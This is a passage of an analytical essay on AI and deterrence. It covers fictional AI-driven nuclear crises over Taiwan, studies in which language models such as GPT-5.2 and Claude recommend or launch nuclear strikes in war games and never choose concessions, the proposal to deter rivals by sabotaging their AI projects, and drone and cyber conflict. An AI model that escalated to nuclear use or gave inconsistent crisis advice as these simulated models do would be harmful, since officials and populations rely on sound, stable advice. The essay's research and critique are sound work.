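Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional crises over Taiwan in 2030. In the first, China and the United States have each rushed an AI advisory system into service before they finished testing it. Just after American officials visit Taipei, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | The collision sinks the Chinese vessel, which was gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters |
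| 06:50 | Bots, faked videos and false-flag operations push events past the point at which Beijing had planned to act |
| 07:15 | Hackers attack American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese mobile nuclear launchers appear to move |
| 07:20–07:25 | The American system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait |
| 07:35–07:45 | The Chinese system warns of an American first strike and recommends conventional attacks on Guam and other targets |
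| 07:50 | Chinese leaders authorise the attacks |
| 07:55 | The American system warns that the attacks are coming and recommends a limited nuclear strike |

The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions. People approve every strike in this story, but each side's software treats the other's precautions as evidence of aggression, and leaders have only minutes to question the software's advice.

The second crisis begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds by bombing a naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China concludes that the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning.

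Johnson says his scenarios illustrate and test assumptions rather than predict events, and he concedes that this kind of fiction relies on unfalsifiable claims. He still concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model, but they cannot do so. Because the author chose the ending, a story cannot show how likely a chain of events is, though it can show that the chain is coherent and help readers find the points where somebody might have broken it.

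The first story depends on leaders accepting the software's advice three times: to send the bomber, to attack Guam and to use nuclear weapons. If they accepted it half the time at each step, one such collision in eight would end in nuclear war. If they accepted it one time in five, one in 125 would. The last step is the least convincing, because Johnson gives no reason why a president with powerful conventional forces would agree within minutes to a nuclear strike meant to make Beijing stop.

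Neither story involves a government launching a small attack because nuclear deterrence makes it look safe, so neither tests the first half of the paradox. One crisis starts with an accident and the other with a full-scale invasion, which an ailing Xi Jinping orders to secure his legacy. Both scenarios focus on losing control of a conflict and offer little explanation of why rivals start one.

"Illusory" is also too strong, because a limit that might fail can still restrain governments most of the time. India and Pakistan have stayed below it in every crisis since 1998.

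### Drones, software and fake videos in May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 resembled Johnson's second story in one respect. India attacked Pakistani air bases, some of which Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear weapon. One case cannot show that such attacks are safe, but it does show that they can occur without the nuclear response in Johnson's story.

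Drones are the best-documented new technology in that conflict. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them against 36 places on the night of 8 May, probably to test India's air defences. Pakistan claimed to have brought down dozens of Israeli-made drones that India launched. Neither side's count is reliable. A drone also doesn't need AI, since a pilot can steer it by radio or an operator can program its route in advance.

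The drones let both governments keep fighting without sending pilots across the border, so neither had to worry about a captured airman, as India did in 2019. But that airman's release also helped end the 2019 crisis, and a downed drone leaves no prisoner to release. The two sides still escalated to heavier attacks, firing missiles at each other's air bases within three nights. If Schram is right that nuclear danger grows with the length of a war, cheap weapons could add to that danger by letting both sides keep fighting.

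There is much less evidence on AI-assisted targeting. Indian Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said in October 2025 that the army had used AI software to combine intelligence and identify threats. This is the army's own account of its performance, and it does not show that the software changed what India attacked or when.

False information spread widely. An altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Indian television channels also reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never happened, though that error did not require AI. These stories may have made it riskier for either government to look weak, but there is no good evidence that they changed a military decision.

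The unconfirmed report that Pakistan was about to convene its nuclear command authority probably affected events by helping to draw in the United States. If fabricated media ever affect a crisis in South Asia, they may do so in the same way, by alarming a foreign government with influence over one of the rivals.

### Language models in simulated crises

Militaries and diplomats are beginning to use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have therefore put these models in charge of imaginary states, or asked them to advise real ones, to see how readily the models escalate.

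In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied which state the model advised, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of these answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, with India among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues point out that these differences may partly reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten early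 nuclear use. Still, Pakistani and Indian officials who asked the same model about the same crisis could get different advice.

The answers also varied from run to run, matching across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the exercise could change whether a model launched a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its 30 runs in English and in none of its 30 runs in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Because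 only one side was nuclear-armed, the experiment did not directly test deterrence between nuclear rivals.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concession options. When one player made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

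Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's game, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. This fits Johnson's worry about losing control, though Payne had written the accident rule into the game.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

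| Exercise | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: a single multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: English prompt, opponent unable to retaliate | 100% of runs |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a game in Payne's study offered many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a multiple-choice question offered only one. Payne's deadlines also came with different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a range this wide suggests the results depend at least as much on the design of the exercise as on any consistent tendency in the model.

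It is even harder to draw conclusions about human leaders. A model has no country to lose and does not fear death, whereas fear is central to Cohen's account of Khrushchev and Mao. Payne's models were also playing a game they could win, and Touchent's prompt told the models that their leaders expected victory. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic simulations are still scarce. In one such comparison, a 2024 war game between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

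Models had already escalated in a 2024 experiment described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Five models each ran a simulated world of eight countries, and all five showed some escalation even from a neutral start. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of secure arsenals on limited war, which is the subject of the paradox. A direct test would make two arsenals more or less secure, keep everything else the same, and count how often the players started a limited war.

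The simulations are more useful as warnings about using software to advise officials. Software that produces different answers to the same question is a poor guide in a crisis, and an official who asks only once would not notice the inconsistency.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also use automation to make a nuclear threat more believable. Opponents may doubt that a leader would order a suicidal attack, but a computer would launch as programmed. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker.

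In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea on British citizens and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically. Both versions state that Western intelligence has confirmed the order.

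In the first study, with 800 citizens in 2023, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20% compared with 11%). A second study, with about 1,060 citizens, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

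In the third study, 117 members of parliament each read both versions. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so greater credibility cannot explain the drop. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, the politicians either felt less sure of their estimate or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the study did not test either explanation.

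The scenario is a version of the escalation-risk mechanism, and Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to Kargil. With automation, small replies carry a nuclear risk as well as large ones. In the earlier worked example, the defender gave up entirely once the nuclear risk of a limited reply reached 0.5%, and a machine that launches at the first sign of a missile could easily raise the risk to that level.

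However, the attacker would face the same danger, since a false alarm could start a war that destroys it too. It would also have to convince its opponent that the system was switched on. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was, but in a real crisis the defender might suspect a bluff. Schram raised the same objection to claims about nuclear forces on a hair trigger.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Their count includes Russia, although Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. Such pledges are easy to break, but leaders have a selfish reason to keep them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders usually want to avoid committing themselves in advance and to decide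 for themselves when a conflict escalates.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks there is a great deal of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence, especially among people in the AI industry. She argues that AI is more like electricity, which improves many other things, than like a nuclear weapon. Its effect on deterrence will therefore depend on whether it is used to sort intelligence, advise commanders, steer drones or defend computer networks.

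The speed of AI can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. It makes a threat of punishment more believable, because the target has less chance of stopping it. But deterrence also requires the target to believe that it will be spared if it complies, which is harder to believe if nobody can halt the punishment in time. Accurate intelligence should reduce the misunderstandings that start wars, provided the software is reliable. States also find it harder to display AI than missiles, because secrecy protects its value and even its designers cannot fully explain what it does.

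Lonergan does not test the propositions in her essay, and she deliberately limited it to the technology of late 2025. The essay is therefore stronger as an argument against sweeping predictions, including Johnson's, than as evidence that the dangers are small.

Some of those dangers depend on whether AI can find hidden nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could track mobile missile launchers and sensor networks could follow submarines. A state that feared losing its arsenal this way might fire early in a crisis or automate more of its launch decisions. Lonergan cites a contrary argument by Edward Geist, who expects AI to be at least as useful for deception. If AI becomes a "fog of war machine" that hides launchers behind decoys and false signals, arsenals could remain secure.

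*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the more a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Secure arsenals may embolden rivals to fight limited wars, as Snyder reasoned, but they also remove a reason to automate the decisions that could turn a limited war into a nuclear one. Pakistan has more reason than India to worry about its ability to retaliate, because most of its nuclear launchers are on land, where drones could look for them, while India has begun to deploy nuclear missiles at sea.

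## Whether great powers could deter each other over advanced AI

Snyder's argument starts from a stable nuclear balance. For AI to affect smaller conflicts in the same way, some threat would have to keep great powers from pursuing decisive AI capabilities. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in early 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper presents MAIM both as a forecast of how states will behave and as an arrangement that governments should try to make safer.

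### How MAIM would work

A government would have reason to fear a rival that was about to build superintelligence. The rival might keep control of the AI and become too powerful to resist, or it might lose control of the AI, which could then threaten every country. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this prospect a national security emergency for other states, which might threaten sabotage rather than give up power.

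In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A state with a lead of only months could then pull far ahead and develop drones, cyberweapons and missile defences faster than anyone could counter them. In the extreme case, these weapons would defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Short of that, they could give the state subnuclear dominance, an overwhelming advantage in every kind of fighting below nuclear war, so that a rival with a working nuclear arsenal could still lose every smaller conflict.

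Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. They would begin with espionage, to learn how far the rival had got. They could then secretly corrupt its training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Open cyberattacks would follow, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would be wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds more extreme possibilities, such as killing leading researchers or exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the United States. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to stop and shows the attacker whether anything harsher is necessary.

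Hendrycks and his co-authors also proposed ways to make these threats less dangerous. Governments would discuss their red lines, tie sabotage to stated security interests, and accept inspections. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to break out. Nuclear powers hide their weapons and leave their cities exposed, whereas MAIM would leave exposed the AI projects that rivals fear.

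### Building a capability and using one

Nuclear deterrence between great powers stops them from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM would stop them from building something. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, describing MAIM as preemption and comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was bombed in 2025, while the United States and China both have them. The Soviet Union might have been able to destroy most of China's small arsenal in 1969, but it did not try.

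In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they say a government might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what AI deterrence lacks. A nuclear first strike is worth launching only if the prize is greater than

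(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but 9,100 if it has a 10% chance. Secure arsenals therefore make a first strike absurd. The paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent, because the loser could not hit back at a winner that dominated it in every field. Waiting would not keep the loser safe.

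Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that the sabotage would happen before any state won the AI race. That is fair, but it makes deterrence depend on timing. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can absorb an attack, find out what happened and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits until it is certain may act too late to stop its rival.

| Condition for deterrence | Between nuclear powers | Under MAIM |
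|---|---|---|
| A recognisable threshold | A nuclear attack | "Destabilising" AI work, such as fully automated AI research |
| Visible violations | Radars and satellites detect missile launches | Spies or inspectors have to judge what happens inside laboratories |
| A credible response that survives attack | Submarines and hidden missiles can still retaliate | Sabotage has to work before the rival's project succeeds |
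| A cost high enough to deter | The loss of the attacker's cities | Delay or loss of the project, and some risk of war |
| A clear gap between what is deterred and what is tolerated | States may own nuclear weapons but not fire them | Ordinary AI development shades into the forbidden kind |

Wildeford and Delaney made a similar comparison on seven points in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They judged that MAIM failed on four and was doubtful on the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful, partly because nuclear deterrence has survived without fully meeting its supposed conditions. For example, Pakistan keeps its nuclear threshold vague, and American warning systems produced frequent false alarms during the Cold War. But the table identifies where MAIM would be most likely to fail.

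### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney expect salami slicing, in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI explains that AI makes this easy because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, even if nobody trained it for that. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools. A commercial product therefore needs very little further development to become a system that could automate research.

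Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help would be recognisable enough. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO airspace, who do not know exactly what would get them shot down but would probably be bolder if there were no risk of it.

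The grid example is weak because governments may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway. India's conduct since 2016 is a better guide to how vague thresholds work, because its attacks on Pakistan escalated in steps without bringing a nuclear response. A vague threat may deter a sudden large violation well but a series of small ones poorly.

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project in response. States evidently tolerate partly automated research, so the red line must lie somewhere between that and full automation. No government has said where it is.

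### Seeing a violation in time

A government also has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, warns against relying on chips, computing power and data centres just because they are the easiest things to count. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. At least a dozen American laboratories were also developing advanced models at the time, and many of these laboratories worked at several sites.

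A government might miss a rival's real bid for dominance, or it might attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Either mistake could be disastrous. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a dangerous project existed in one year out of fifty, and intelligence agencies spotted it nine times in ten but also raised an alarm in one harmless year out of ten, fewer than one alarm in six would be real.

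Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it cannot see them until inspections begin. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail. Spying has its own drawback, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its secrets.

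Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not give any state better intelligence on its rivals. But their reply shows only that the world would be dangerous either way, not that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

The critics disagree about how fast AI will progress. MIRI thinks a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond, and Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a takeoff lasting "minutes, hours, or days". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will offer total dominance or justify a war to prevent it. These objections cannot both be right, but either would undermine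 MAIM if correct. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, China may be caught off guard, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain an advantage worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in between, with a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence.

### Whether sabotage would succeed

Today's most advanced AI is vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to bury easily. Few companies can make the best chips, and security at most laboratories was lax when they wrote. Protecting all of this would take years and slow an AI project down.

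Slowing a rival's AI project is much easier than stopping it. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached. Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

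David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, had also watched players sabotage each other in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides commonly used covert attacks, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that mutual sabotage could become a routine part of the race.

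Even successful deterrence might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that attacks on data centres would not stop researchers from improving algorithms and hardware. Developers could eventually train advanced systems on smaller or more scattered groups of computers, which are harder to find and destroy. AI might also learn to repair software flaws so quickly that cyberattacks stopped working. States would then have to threaten missile strikes, perhaps on a building they only suspected of housing the project.

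Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think a temporary delay could be valuable, because it would give researchers time to work on AI safety. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

### What would happen after an attack

Deterrence also requires the threatened loss to outweigh the expected gain. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives in to MAIM loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if it kept going and its rival sabotaged it, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined state towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. They also count on further escalation, which would threaten the state with more than the loss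 of its project.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on that further danger. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 to the state racing for it, its project costs 10, and its rival would lose 2,000 by being dominated. Sabotage stops the project half the time, and each side would lose 50,000 in a nuclear war.

| Chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war | Rival's expected gain from sabotage | Racing state's expected gain if the rival tries sabotage | Result |
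|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000 − 100 = +900 | 500 − 10 − 100 = +390 | The state races and puts up with sabotage |
| 1.5% | 1,000 − 750 = +250 | 500 − 10 − 750 = −260 | The state does not race |
| 3% | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | 500 − 10 − 1,500 = −1,010 | The rival dares not attack, so the state races unopposed |

In this example, MAIM works only if the risk of war is between about 1% and 2%. The punishment is too mild if the risk is lower, and the threat is not believable if it is higher. If sabotage worked nine times in ten, the range would widen to between about 0.2% and 3.6%. This wider range is the best argument for leaving AI projects vulnerable, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. But both governments would also have to judge the risk similarly, with no experience to guide them.

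Wildeford and Delaney think it may be too risky for China to carry out its threat. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which they read as warning that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of warning to show that vague threats deter. If such warnings do deter, they will also deter China from the more serious cyberattacks that MAIM requires.

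Secrecy might reduce the risk of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, because a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start. They also say early attacks can signal that a line has been crossed. It is difficult for the same attack to send that signal and avoid retaliation. If engineers mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault, they miss the signal, and if they can tell who was responsible, their government can retaliate.

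The greatest danger is that each side attacks because it expects the other to. Arnold describes a government reasoning that its rival will strike if the rival believes the government is close to superintelligence, so the government had better strike first. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would face these pressures anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. That is persuasive if both governments have agreed on the steps before a crisis. Otherwise, a covert attack that one side considers mild may look to the other like the start of a war.

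### The position in December 2026

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as its policy. Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on the views of Chinese officials and experts described a more gradual contest, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also saw no sign yet that China was determined to race to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's declaration, reported that September, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which presents AI as a race but doesn't threaten to sabotage anyone's laboratories.

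In April 2025, MIRI could point only to export controls as an existing attempt to hold back a rival's AI. These slow a rival down whatever it does, so they give it no reason to avoid any particular step. Intelligence agencies may well have prepared cyberattacks on foreign AI projects, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider part of their normal work. But such plans cannot deter a government that does not know about them.

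In December 2025 Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would emerge, relying on personal judgment. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions the delay happens at the second step, so its probability is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

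AI companies have also made their own proposals. In *AIpocalypse Now*, a sceptical essay from September, Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, as saying that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside the leading companies, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Ferguson complained that almost everyone had agreed with this overnight.

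Such a slowdown could supply some of what MAIM lacks, since shared standards might define a threshold and evaluators could see whether a company had crossed it. A slowdown by American companies might also keep the gap with China small enough that Beijing had less to fear. But a company's promise to slow down does not threaten anybody, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators who reported only to American companies or regulators. A government that wanted to win the race could also press its companies to speed up again. The proposals would support AI deterrence only if governments took them over and let their rivals check compliance.

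Researchers at RAND favour basing stability on resilience instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their data centres, infrastructure and ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their approach is closer than MAIM to a nuclear second-strike capability, because a state that can survive whatever its rival's AI does has less reason to strike early. Governments could not easily combine resilience with MAIM, since protecting a data centre from attack also weakens the threat to sabotage it.

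### Stable and fragile AI deterrence

AI deterrence would be stable if both great powers trusted that neither would rush for dominance and that a dispute over AI was very unlikely to end in war. The low-risk mechanism would then apply, and each could spy on the other, interfere with its computers and compete through clients with little fear of escalation. Nuclear deterrence may encourage limited conflict as a side effect, but MAIM would need the threat of sabotage, and probably some actual sabotage, to keep working. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis described partly resembled this, in that covert attacks were common and both sides kept developing AI.

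If AI deterrence were fragile, the escalation-risk mechanism would matter more. A great power that feared that any clash might lead to strikes on its data centres, or to nuclear war, would be slower to respond with full force. A weaker state could exploit that caution, as Pakistan has tried to exploit India's. Russia might be such a state. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack foreign AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. But if even a minor provocation seemed likely to start that war, the weaker state would also have reason to hold back.

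The fragile kind of deterrence looks more likely, because the red lines are unclear, violations are hard to detect, and sabotage would probably only cause delay. Neither kind exists yet. Fear of nuclear war is still the main reason the United States and China don't fight, including over AI.

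## Whether AI deterrence would encourage regional coercion, cyber operations and proxy war

The argument that AI deterrence would free smaller states to fight has four premises:

1. Great powers deter each other from seeking decisive AI capabilities.
2. Regional states believe that their own lesser uses of AI fall below the threshold that the great powers defend.
3. AI makes those lesser uses worth having.
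4. Fear of a confrontation between the great powers would otherwise have held regional states back.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so someone who thinks each is 70% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a 24% chance.

### Where the argument is weakest

The great powers do not yet deter each other over AI, so AI deterrence cannot explain what regional states did with AI in 2026. Nuclear deterrence might explain some of it, since the researchers on the Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast count cyber operations among the indirect conflicts that nuclear weapons encourage. AI deterrence would matter only if it added to that effect, and a second reason for the United States and China not to fight each other might change little for their client states.

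It is also unclear which uses of AI would count as lesser ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the possible "superweapons" that might let one state dominate others. A regional state that shut down its neighbour's power grid would be using a small version of that weapon. The paper also recommends that governments keep advanced AI chips away from "rogue actors", a term that covers small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. Great powers that followed this strategy would watch how some regional states used AI.

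A drone patrol is plainly below any threshold concerning superintelligence, and a giant new data centre might be above it. Cyberattacks on infrastructure fall in between. The premise is about what regional leaders believe, so the best evidence would come from the leaders themselves. For Pakistan, that evidence came from Musharraf's speech and Kapur's interviews.

Two of the premises are also hard to satisfy together. The smaller an operation is, the safer a regional state can feel from the great powers, but the less likely that fear of them was holding it back. States don't expect the United States and China to go to war over a hacked ministry, so fear of such a war is unlikely to deter the hack. Fear of a great-power confrontation could plausibly stop a state from blacking out a capital city, but the state could not be confident that the great powers would ignore that attack. The argument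 works best for operations serious enough to worry a patron but clearly unrelated to superintelligence, such as a large drone attack on an ally's oil terminals.

### Coercion with drones and surveillance

Kempkey and colleagues argue that cheap drones let secondary states and armed groups do what once required a major power's industry. Their use can spread quickly. In Mexico, drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Most of the saving comes from the low price of the aircraft. AI mainly adds scale, because software that steers a drone or picks out targets lets one operator handle more drones.

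The cartels' attacks multiplied before anyone had proposed MAIM. The cartels had a cheap weapon and a use for it, so a standoff between great powers probably would not have influenced them.

Deniability is of limited use for coercion. To coerce a neighbour, a state has to make clear who is threatening it and what would make the attacks stop. A state can harass people with unmarked drones, but it cannot use them to back a demand unless somebody admits to sending them. When India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other in May 2025, neither doubted whose they were.

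AI-assisted surveillance might help a regional state judge whether a patron would defend its client. Kempkey and colleagues expect it to make a new patron's untested commitments easier to probe. But surveillance shows where a patron's forces are, and the patron may decide to use them only after an attack. In 1950, better surveillance would probably have confirmed Kim Il Sung's mistaken belief that the Americans would not intervene.

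So far there is much more evidence of drones in fighting than of drones winning concessions.

### The paradox in cyberspace

Lindsay and Gartzke's *Coercion through Cyberspace* applied the paradox to cyber conflict. In this version, states avoid attacks that would kill people or wreck an economy, because the victim might retaliate by force, but they go on spying, stealing and disrupting below that level. War on the Rocks reported a similar view among scholars who doubt that cyber conflict will lead to war. They think deterrence and tacit bargaining have limited how far rivals are willing to go.

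The Cato Institute found a similar pattern in data from 2000 to 2016, when few cyber operations were meant to have a dramatic or decisive effect. Attacks in those years neither provoked nor deterred further attacks.

The same pattern would appear if serious cyberattacks were difficult to carry out or of little use. Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberwar alone cannot conquer territory and usually cannot coerce. It mainly supplements ordinary military force, so it tends to help states that are already powerful. If that is right, a weak regional state has little to gain from a major cyberattack, which could explain its restraint without deterrence.

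AI may help settle the question, because if serious attacks become easy and states still avoid them, deterrence will look like the better explanation for their restraint. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

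The danger of a cyber operation also depends on when it happens. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argued that a cyber operation can release pressure in calm periods, because it lets a government act against a rival without using force, but that the same operation might start a war in a crisis. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argued that attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence during a nuclear crisis. If India or Pakistan sent an AI agent to disrupt the other's ordinary military communications, the agent might stray into nuclear control systems without being ordered to.

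### AI-enabled cyber operations in 2026

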